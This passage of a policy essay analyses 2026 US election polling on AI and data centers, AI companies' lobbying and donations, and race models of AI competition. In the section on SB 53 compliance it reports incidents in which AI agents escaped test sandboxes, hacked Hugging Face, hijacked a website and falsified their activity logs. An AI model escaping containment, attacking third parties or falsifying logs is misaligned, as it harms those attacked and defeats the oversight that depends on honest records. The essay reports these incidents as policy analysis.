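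A question that allowed only one answer would be more useful, but the published one seems to have left AI out. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports CNN's results for voters' top concern:

| Top concern | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Economy | 39% |
| Democracy | 32% |
| Immigration | 14% |
| Health care | 8% |
| Foreign policy | 4% |
| Crime | 3% |

These shares add up to 100%, so voters probably had no option to choose AI. The list is therefore not evidence that AI was unimportant.

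### How many voters think AI is harmful

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit. Other polls in 2026 found lower figures. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society, and in a Gallup poll earlier in the year, 39% of adults said it did more harm than good.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. Gallup has let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many who are unsure choose that. If a poll offers only harm or help, they have to pick one or skip the question. The exit poll also covered only voters, while the other two covered all adults. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is bad for society, and CBS News (2026) found that the 2026 electorate was slightly more Democratic than the previous two.

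So the exit poll is weak evidence that opinion of AI got much worse in the last month of the campaign. It does suggest that the people who voted were at least as worried about AI as the general public, and voters' views matter more to legislators than nonvoters' views.

The same problem affects polls about local data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 76% of voters in the exit poll said they would oppose a new one in their community. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites an October CNBC poll in which 63% of voters didn't want one nearby and 13% would support one, leaving about a quarter who took neither side. Among those who took a side, 83% were opposed, so the higher exit-poll figure could easily come from pushing undecided voters to answer.

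### Data centers on the ballot

Where data centers were on the ballot, voters restricted them by large margins. Bans won 77% of the vote in Edgewater, Florida, and 82% in Alhambra, California, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). The measures included permanent bans, temporary pauses, limits on energy use and advisory votes that only urged officials to act.

Published counts of the results differ:

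| Source of the count | Measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballotpedia and CNBC, in The Free Press Journal | 41 in 10 states | Restrictions won all but one |
| Truthout | 41 in 13 states | 40 passed |
| Reason | 41 | Restrictions won all but two |
| Stateline, in The Free Press Journal | About 45 | 33 passed or leading on election night, about a dozen uncounted |
| NDTV Profit | Not given | 43 cities voted for restrictions |

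The Stateline count is low mainly because it stopped on election night. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two losses the next afternoon, when some results were still unofficial. The trackers also seem to disagree about which measures to count. A Talking Points Memo article counts 40 wins out of 41 but includes a Kansas restriction on a type of battery storage. Forty of 41 is probably close to right, and the conclusion is the same with any of these counts.

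Ohio had 21 measures in 18 communities, so at least one community must have voted on more than one. Truthout counts bans in 11 Ohio municipalities and other restrictions in 7, which matches the total of 18.

Measures to restrict data centers usually reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organized or a company has proposed a project, so their 98% success rate can't be generalized to all American towns. But opposition in national polls is so broad that many other towns would probably vote the same way.

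### Power, water, noise and AI itself

Most people who object to a data center don't seem to be objecting to what its computers do. The survey researchers who wrote the Talking Points Memo article had polled a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults in August 2026. Sixty-five percent opposed data centers in their communities, including 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The researchers then asked people to explain their opposition in their own words:

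| Reason given | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment, including water supplies | 28% |
| Quality of life, such as noise | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

About one in eight mentioned AI or its developers. A rule requiring data centers to pay for their own power and recycle their water would address more of these complaints than a rule on model testing.

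Utility costs rank last in this survey, yet Reason calls electricity prices voters' main concern about data centers. A postelection poll by Hart Research found that voters in competitive districts blamed data centers more than anything else for rising energy prices, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The two surveys asked different questions, and a voter may mention water first when explaining her opposition but still blame data centers when asked about her electricity bill. The Hart findings come from a memo by Climate Power, an advocacy group that wants data centers to run on clean energy, and NJTODAY.NEWS did not review them independently.

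Supporters of Trump's political movement distinguish especially clearly between data centers and AI development. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. But 40% opposed a data center less than 10 miles from their homes, while 29% favored one. A Republican legislator from a strongly pro-Trump district could therefore vote against both a data center and a frontier safety law and be in line with his voters on both.

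The two issues are partly connected. CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose data centers in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to them. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers stand for people's fear of being "replaced by AI". A data center may be the only part of the AI industry that people with this fear can vote against.

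### Governor Abbott changes his mind

In Texas, the governor responded to voters before the election. Greg Abbott, a Republican, said in 2025 that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development." In 2026, as opposition to data centers grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing new permits for them. The consumer group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin.

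Abbott still lost to his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium on data center construction. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general, also turned against data centers and lost the race for an open Senate seat to James Talarico.

Abbott's reversal is what Stimson, Mackuen and Erikson call rational anticipation. He might have lost by more if he had kept promoting data centers, so his defeat doesn't show that he misjudged the voters. Steinhauser thought Abbott might have done better if he had changed his position earlier and more strongly, but doubted that this would have saved him, given the size of the defeat.

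Other issues hurt Texas Republicans. About 2 in 10 Texas voters said inflation had caused them "severe" hardship, and about three-quarters of those backed Talarico, according to Boston 25 News. About two-thirds said Paxton lacked the character to be a senator.

Electoral pressure affected companies that wanted to build data centers in Texas, whether or not it changed the election result. The governor restricted permits before the election, and his successor has promised to go further. Trump, who can't run again, kept praising data centers. Fear of losing office may explain some of this difference, although Trump may also believe more strongly in the projects.

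Nothing similar happened on frontier models in Texas. Abbott gave ground on land and permits, where his voters had a clear and immediate complaint.

### Did AI win votes for Democrats?

Democrats who campaigned against data centers ended long periods of Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). They might have won without the issue. CBS News called the election a referendum on Trump and found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that Democrats had the advantage on every issue except immigration. Their lead on any one issue is therefore weak evidence of why people voted for them.

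The same objection applies to Climate Power's most striking claim. The group says neither party had an advantage on data centers in August, but Democrats led on the issue by 21 points among voters in competitive districts by Election Day. Democratic campaigning may have persuaded people. But some voters who had decided to vote Democratic because of prices may also have started to prefer the party on other issues, including data centers.

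The August survey in Talking Points Memo was an attempt to separate these possibilities. Among people who opposed local data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, a lead of 23 points. Much of that lead exists because Democrats are more likely than Republicans to oppose data centers. If Democrats, independents and Republicans were equally numerous, all party supporters voted for their own side and independents split evenly, the survey's levels of opposition in each group would give Democrats a lead of about 12 points among opponents without the issue changing anyone's vote.

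The researchers therefore controlled for party, ideology and demographics. People who opposed data centers were still more likely to intend to vote Democratic than similar people who didn't. This is the best available evidence that the issue may have affected votes, but the article doesn't give the size of the difference, which could decide dozens of races if it were ten points but only the closest ones if it were one point.

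The direction of cause is also uncertain. Some people may have turned against data centers because Democratic candidates they already liked were campaigning against the centers. Anger at Trump could also produce a link in the survey between views of data centers and voting. Independents with the same ideology can differ in how angry they are at him, and the angrier ones may also be more suspicious of an industry he supports.

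Other evidence suggests that party loyalty limited the effect. Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data center in their area, yet Republicans still predominantly voted for Republican candidates, according to CBS News. Many Democratic candidates shared these voters' view of data centers. Reason reports that before the election, operatives from both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were doing poorly with voters.

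Campaign advertising offers a rough test of whether AI data centers were a winning issue, because candidates differed in how much they used it. According to Climate Power's memo, which cites the tracking firm AdImpact, candidates and groups spent $311 million on advertisements that mentioned AI data centers, in 137 races. Democrats accounted for $234 million and Republicans for $71 million. Reason cites an analysis that found Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

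These candidates may have done worse because their districts were harder to win, rather than because of the advertisements, since campaigns spend most in close races. Another explanation, from Reason, is that so many Republicans had turned against data centers that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. If so, the issue could have changed both parties' policies without winning either one many votes.

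A better study would check whether candidates who campaigned on AI did better than expected, given their district's usual party vote and the national swing. Researchers could also interview the same voters before and after the campaign. The case for a real effect would be much stronger if people who opposed data centers in the spring moved toward Democrats more than others who were equally unhappy about prices and Trump.

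### What politicians believe happened

Even a mistaken belief about why candidates lost can affect policy. Republican strategists were worried about data centers well before the vote. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown ran advertisements calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Truthout reports that the National Republican Senatorial Committee said in an internal memo that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else in the race, and warned that if he lost and they were blamed, politicians across the country would avoid data centers.

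Husted lost to Brown. CBS News reported that voters who opposed data centers in their community favored Brown, as did voters who thought the economy was bad. A senator worried about the next election may take opposition to data centers seriously even if the economy mattered more.

Many people who publicly explained the results had an interest in a particular explanation. Carson, whose group paid for candidates who supported regulation, called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to NDTV Profit. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI election was "wish-casting". More surprisingly, Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist who works on technology and telecommunications, told Miller and colleagues that AI and data centers had certainly been a factor and that "beat China"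 had not resonated where it needed to. If other Republicans agree, they may rely less on that argument against AI bills.

### The new Congress

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three seats not counted. Democrats won 215 in 2024. They will also hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments.

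The change in party control will affect AI policy even if AI changed few votes. Democrats will chair the committees that hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills move forward. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts promised to send technology executives a large number of subpoenas.

Passing a law will be harder. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." The Republican senators whose votes Democrats would need come mostly from states where Republicans were safe even in a bad year. Those senators have more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat, so the national backlash against data centers may not affect them much.

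Some of the cooperation such a law would need already exists. In November, House members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with two Democrats and one Republican as co-chairs and more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write AI bills and advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

Democrats haven't settled who will lead their work on AI. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January, did not rule out a special AI committee. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one because it would take over part of their jurisdiction.

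## How AI developers have responded

In 2024, OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. Two years later, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, the milder law the state passed instead. There is much less evidence that voters have changed how OpenAI or any other frontier developer trains and releases its models.

A developer can respond to political pressure by obeying new laws, lobbying for different ones, funding different politicians, or changing how it builds and releases models. A company could change its lobbying and donations without doing any more safety testing.

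### Compliance with SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws, so it is the only one of the three with a record of compliance so far. Large AI companies already did many of the things it requires, according to The Decoder's *California passes first sweeping AI safety law*. They published model cards, for example, which describe what a model can do and how it performed in tests.

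A company publishing such documents today is weak evidence that the law changed its behavior. The law may matter more for companies that lagged behind, such as xAI, which had drawn criticism for not releasing its safety tests. It could also stop companies from dropping these practices under competitive pressure.

The largest developers must now send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They also send incident reports to the same office, but the public won't necessarily hear about them.

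At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

The hearing was about the law's first serious test, when OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

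California's exclusion may be narrower than that. Utah's similar bill excluded deception only in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, and its agents falsified parts of their activity logs. If California's exclusion is equally narrow, a lawyer could argue that the false logs counted as reportable deception. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack, which may settle the question.

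Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He was running for Congress on his AI record when he said so.

Although SB 53 didn't require it, OpenAI published an account of the hack and let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But Hugging Face had already announced the breach. Mission Local reports that the investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed something irregular weeks earlier, in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Reuters later tied OpenAI to another, previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. So when the law doesn't require a report, the public may learn only what a company chooses to reveal or what its victims and journalists find out.

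It may be too early to judge SB 53 by its effects on companies. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence about AI risks for later rules. (Two of the report's writers have since joined Anthropic and the state office that receives companies' incident reports.) Companies design their own safety practices, and officials check their claims. The state still has to decide how detailed the companies' safety plans must be and how to sort incident reports. But a law can't produce much evidence about the most serious incidents if companies don't have to report them.

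### What companies ask lawmakers for

OpenAI's lobbying has changed more than its compliance:

| When | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 in California |
| 2025 | Raised objections to SB 53 |
| First half of 2026 | Dropped its support for an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability and endorsed SB 315, which requires audits |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53 |
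| September 2026 | Called for mandatory national rules |

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, writes that it did, while Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) mentions only its "concerns". Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates the opposition to 2024, which must be a confusion with SB 1047. If OpenAI only had concerns about SB 53, its later call to strengthen the law was a smaller change of position than it appears.

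Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that OpenAI employees were disappointed by the company's support for the liability shield bill in Illinois. In the following weeks, OpenAI stopped supporting that bill and endorsed SB 315. This change came before the Hugging Face hack and the November election, so neither can explain it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called the new approach "reverse federalism", meaning that the Illinois, New York and California laws could set the standard for a federal one.

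Employees also confronted Lehane at a tense meeting in May about the company's links to the super PAC Leading the Future. The meeting can't have started the change in lobbying, because OpenAI's representative had already spoken well of the three state laws in April, but earlier complaints might have started it. Lehane may also have concluded that federal preemption was failing and that three similar state laws were the best alternative.

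OpenAI's August request has a clearer cause. The company asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information, which is close to what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. The request came two weeks after legislators heard that the hack fell outside the law. OpenAI may have been responding to those legislators, but its recent, embarrassing failure would have given it reason to propose a remedy without them.

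Anthropic has changed its position less because it started closer to supporting regulation. It suggested changes that weakened SB 1047 and then endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company said it would prefer federal rules but that AI development would continue whether or not Washington agreed on them.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for regulation of all American frontier developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed it, according to Popular Information's *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession*. President Trump rejected the idea immediately. His opposition makes the endorsements less informative, because a company risks little by supporting a law that the president would probably veto. OpenAI's support for the Illinois audit bill is better evidence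 of a real change, because that bill was likely to pass.

There is less evidence of a shift at Google and Meta. Meta wanted the 2025 moratorium, and by February 2026 it had announced plans to spend $65 million on AI-related campaigns in state elections, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). A corporate committee at Google's parent company, Alphabet, gives to federal candidates of both parties, but the company's position on any safety bill is hard to infer from those donations.

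Transformer reports that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed both New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI, in which Andreessen Horowitz has invested, supported the Illinois bill.

### Who stopped giving money

The Los Angeles Times reports that Leading the Future's early plan was to run advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration, some of which wouldn't mention AI. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same method in 2024. Leading the Future seems to have expected voters to disagree with it about AI, since it would have had less reason to campaign on other subjects if it thought its position was popular.

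Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also knew that supporting AI was unpopular. He praised the few politicians who support it "despite realizing it's not the most popular thing", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, which retells a WIRED interview. By this account, he donated partly to help politicians withstand electoral pressure.

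Brockman and his wife gave the super PAC Leading the Future $25 million and pledged another $25 million for 2026. He withdrew the pledge in September. In an internal message obtained by the New York Times, he wrote that the PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become "so much of a distraction for people here", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

That points to pressure from OpenAI's employees, and other accounts agree. NDTV Profit says OpenAI's president backed down because of "massive pushback" from employees after the campaign against Alex Bores. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on the company's internal Slack messages. According to a summary of that report in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, employees warned that the donations were hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to Anthropic.

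Employees can put this kind of pressure on a company faster than voters, who have to wait for an election and then hope that the winner passes a law. A researcher who is hard to replace can take a job with a competitor next month. Some OpenAI employees have gone beyond complaining and backed a political candidate. Mission Local reports that Wiener's campaign for Congress benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

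Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, gave a different explanation for Brockman's decision. He said that "the pressure is working" and that progressives had made Leading the Future toxic. The two explanations overlap, because a super PAC that the public dislikes is more embarrassing to work alongside. Customers may have added to the pressure. In early 2026, an online campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions over Brockman's support for Trump. Still, Brockman mentioned people at the company in his message, but not voters.

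It's also unclear how far Brockman's donations count as OpenAI's conduct. The company says he gave in a personal capacity and that it does not direct the super PAC, Leading the Future. But Nathan Leamer, who runs the super PAC's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his work. Leading the Future denies ever receiving money from OpenAI.

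Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, broke with the group in mid-October. A spokesperson said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) that Jay Carney, who works for Conway, said Conway regretted ever giving. They suggest that the group courted donors from both parties and then alienated some of them with partisan moves.

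Voters probably influenced Conway's decision more than Brockman's. By September, Conway's firm had hired Carney, a White House press secretary under President Obama, to rebuild relations between the AI industry and Democrats who wanted new rules. Popular Information connects the hiring to the prospect that Republicans would lose Congress. If that's right, Conway was preparing for a change of power, and he might have done the same even if voters had turned against Republicans only over prices.

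An AI developer can improve its relations with Democrats without supporting strict rules. Carney previously ran public policy at Amazon, where a memo credited him with defeating or amending privacy bills in more than 20 states.

Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 but kept spending. In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put total spending by the group and its affiliates at $28.4 million and doubted that it would do anything major. NDTV Profit's figure from after the election was roughly twice as high. The two counts may cover slightly different groups, but the money donors had already given was enough for a large campaign.

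The spending also achieved less than its donors might have hoped. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores in the Manhattan primary, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Lasher's case suggests that the group could help defeat one supporter of regulation without getting an opponent in return. This is a more limited conclusion than Hashim and Irwin's, which is that voters want regulation and no amount of money can overcome this.

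### Training, release and construction

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after security incidents or worrying results in internal tests. In July, OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it escaped its isolated test environment and posted to the software site GitHub, according to KQED. The published explanations for these pauses are about security, and none of them lists voters or legislators as a reason.

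Expected political consequences could have influenced the companies' decisions even though nobody wrote that down. OpenAI paused the model less than four months before an election, and a company that expects hearings and lawsuits after an accident has more reason to be careful. But OpenAI would have had good reason to stop a model that broke out of its test environment even if no politician had been watching. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not welcome another incident like the one involving Hugging Face.

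Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown, in a signed letter. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI about the hack, "to little avail".

According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, which favors regulation, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to stop development if their models approached certain danger levels. If the public's wish for slower development were constraining training decisions, one would expect companies to keep these commitments.

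A promise to pause may be especially hard to keep because a company that stops alone can fall behind its competitors. A state law could impose the same limit on every company, but no state law does so yet.

Local votes are the most direct way for voters to change what companies build, though local bans had delayed very few data centers by November 2026. Voters passed dozens more restrictions on November 3, so companies had had little time to cancel or move projects by early December. A company that already owns land and has arranged a power supply may also prefer to challenge a restriction or wait it out.

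Even when a project moves, the cause may be hard to identify. A developer can abandon a site because electricity is too expensive and blame voters, or abandon it because of voters and blame the price of electricity. The best evidence of voters' influence would be a project that the company gave up soon after a local vote, with financing and a power supply already in place.

### Supporting mild laws to prevent strict ones

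A company that asks for regulation may simply want to choose which regulation it gets. A mild law lets legislators tell voters that they have acted, which makes a stricter one less urgent. The mild law may also cost competitors more than it costs the company that helped write it.

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that legislators weakened SB 53, California's AI safety law, after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI later called the law an "important foundation". By then, OpenAI had little to lose by supporting it, since the leading developers already followed many of its requirements.

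Leading the Future and its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, followed the same pattern in 2026. Build American AI endorsed the Illinois bill only after the legislature had passed it, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after Governor Hochul had weakened it. In 2025, the two groups had run a $10 million campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accuses some industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). As evidence, he cites the super PAC they set up to defeat candidates who favor regulation.

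Companies may also benefit directly from regulation. In his essay, Amodei acknowledged that government rules would let the leading developers coordinate without breaking antitrust law. That advantage is compatible with sincere concern about safety. Developers who fear an unsafe race may need government help to slow down together, because antitrust law could treat a private agreement to do so as collusion.

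Two facts fit the strategic account less well. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audit requirement, while the legislature was still considering it. A company that only wanted the weakest acceptable law would have had reason to join TechNet in opposing the audits. Anthropic supplied about half of the money that Public First raised to elect candidates who favor stricter rules, which a company trying to prevent such rules would have had little reason to do.

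Neither fact is decisive. Audits that only check whether a company follows its own plan may place little burden on OpenAI, and Anthropic may expect strict rules to hurt its competitors more than itself.

Even if AI companies support mild laws only to head off strict ones, voters may still be influencing them. A company has no reason to head off a strict law unless it thinks legislators might pass one, and legislators may be considering it because the public is worried. Voters would then get a weaker law than they wanted.

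Developers' positions on floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, would be a good test of whether they sincerely accept stricter rules. A company that supports state laws mainly to lock in a low national standard should want Congress to stop states from going further, while one that would accept stricter rules has less reason to object if states keep that power. In its August request, OpenAI hinted that state laws could become the basis for a "national standard", which fits either position.

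### Which conduct has changed

OpenAI's lobbying has changed the most, and two major donors, Brockman and Conway, have stopped funding Leading the Future. The evidence best supports the view that Brockman stopped because of employees, and Conway may have stopped because of the coming election. Developers have new duties to report to the state of California, but outsiders can't yet tell how well they comply.

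Companies have changed how they train and release models after incidents and internal tests, but there is no sign that voters caused these changes, and several companies have weakened their promises to pause. So far, companies have mostly made changes that cost them little. An endorsement is nearly free and canceling a donation saves money, while a company that holds back a finished model can lose revenue and its lead over competitors. Local restrictions on data centers could eventually cost companies as much.

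## Why strategic models of AI competition leave voters out

A developer that pauses alone can fall behind its rivals, which limits what public pressure on any one company can achieve. Researchers study this problem with formal models called race models, in which developers or states compete to build advanced AI first and choose how much safety to give up for speed. The best-known race models do not include voters.

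Leaving voters out matters because people use these models to work out what could prevent a dangerous race. Someone who learned the subject from them would think about treaties, trust between rivals and sabotage, but probably not elections.

### A race between development teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that many later ones build on. Several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

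A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster. It is the probability that the winner's AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

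Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team might know its budget, for example, but not how hard AI is to build.

Suppose all n teams have the same safety level s, and one of them cuts its level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 rather than 1 − e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

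With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the risk of disaster is 80%. A higher μ makes the race safer because skill matters more and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners.

Teams behave differently when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety level of just 0.2. For μ = 2, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

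| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never lowers the risk, and ignorance is always safest. More teams usually raise the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four competitors than one.

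Only the teams have choices and payoffs in this model, which leaves out most of the people a disaster would harm. At the highest level of enmity, a team considers losing the race just as bad as an AI disaster. Probably few voters would agree, since most Americans tell pollsters that safety matters more to them than staying ahead.

The simplest way to include the public in the model would be to add a law that sets a minimum safety level. Armstrong and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the danger, such as merging teams or building trust between nations, and suggest that the model could help with "planning and regulating" AI. But they treat regulators as potential users of the model and don't include one as a player in the game. Around May 2017, a reader in a LessWrong discussion, *AI arms race*, proposed adding a government regulator as a parameter.

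### Races between states

Later models often replace the teams with countries. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing over a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or sometimes use a weaker version that it understands better. A state that waits may learn more, but its rival may win in the meantime. If there is a disaster, both states get −1. Otherwise the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e again stands for enmity.

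One result is that safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity and one state ahead, both states always use their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the trailing state waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could make an eventual disaster more likely, because both states would stop waiting.

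A close race can also be safer than an uneven one. A state that is somewhat behind, is hostile to its rival and has a usable weapon may risk using it. If the state catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk.

The "political leaders" in Stafford and colleagues' model weigh their state's power against shared risks, but never their own chances of reelection. The introduction describes citizens as people whom a government puts at risk. Voters could be added to the model as an extra penalty for a leader who uses the technology recklessly. The draft's three extensions instead consider disasters that harm only the state responsible, a technology that never becomes fully safe, and additional competitors. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) also studies a bargain between competitors, in which the one ahead shares discoveries and the one behind gives up a dangerous technology.

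Opinion polls do have a role in a more recent paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). It examines when a state would benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. (The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws is unrelated.) In the paper's model, two states each choose to pause or race, and a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. The result depends mainly on C, which measures how bad losing control would be relative to how good a safe victory would be.

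Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about who would win is set to the lower of the paper's two values. Under the formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and each pauses regardless of what the other does if C is above about 8.9. Between those values, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too. When one state is ahead, there can also be a range of C in which the leader pauses and its rival races.

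Roussel and colleagues use polls as evidence that C is rising. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction, along with expert statements and government actions such as President Biden's 2023 executive order. They admit that public concern doesn't necessarily change policy but argue that expert warnings led to quick political action in this case.

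Events since 2025 weaken that argument for the United States. Most Americans said AI was moving too fast, while the Trump administration attacked state AI laws and the president rejected calls to slow down. In the model, C is the cost that the state perceives, and nothing links citizens' fears to a president's. If the two differ, we can't use polls of citizens to predict whether the state will race.

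In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a theory of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and compare to nuclear deterrence. They do not present it as a solved game. The players are major powers, which can pursue superintelligence, hold back, or sabotage a rival's project. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain the theory in *Against racing to AGI*, each state fears both losing control of AI and a rival gaining a decisive advantage, so it would disrupt a threatening project by covert sabotage, cyberattack or physical attack. In the theory, no state builds superintelligence because each expects this response.

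Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that AI projects might become resistant to hacking and other sabotage, which would leave only the threat of ballistic attacks. Voters would matter most in that case, because a rival has to believe that a president would bomb a data center and accept the consequences at home. The basic theory requires only that states can find and damage each other's projects, so it doesn't need to include voters.

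### Customers instead of voters

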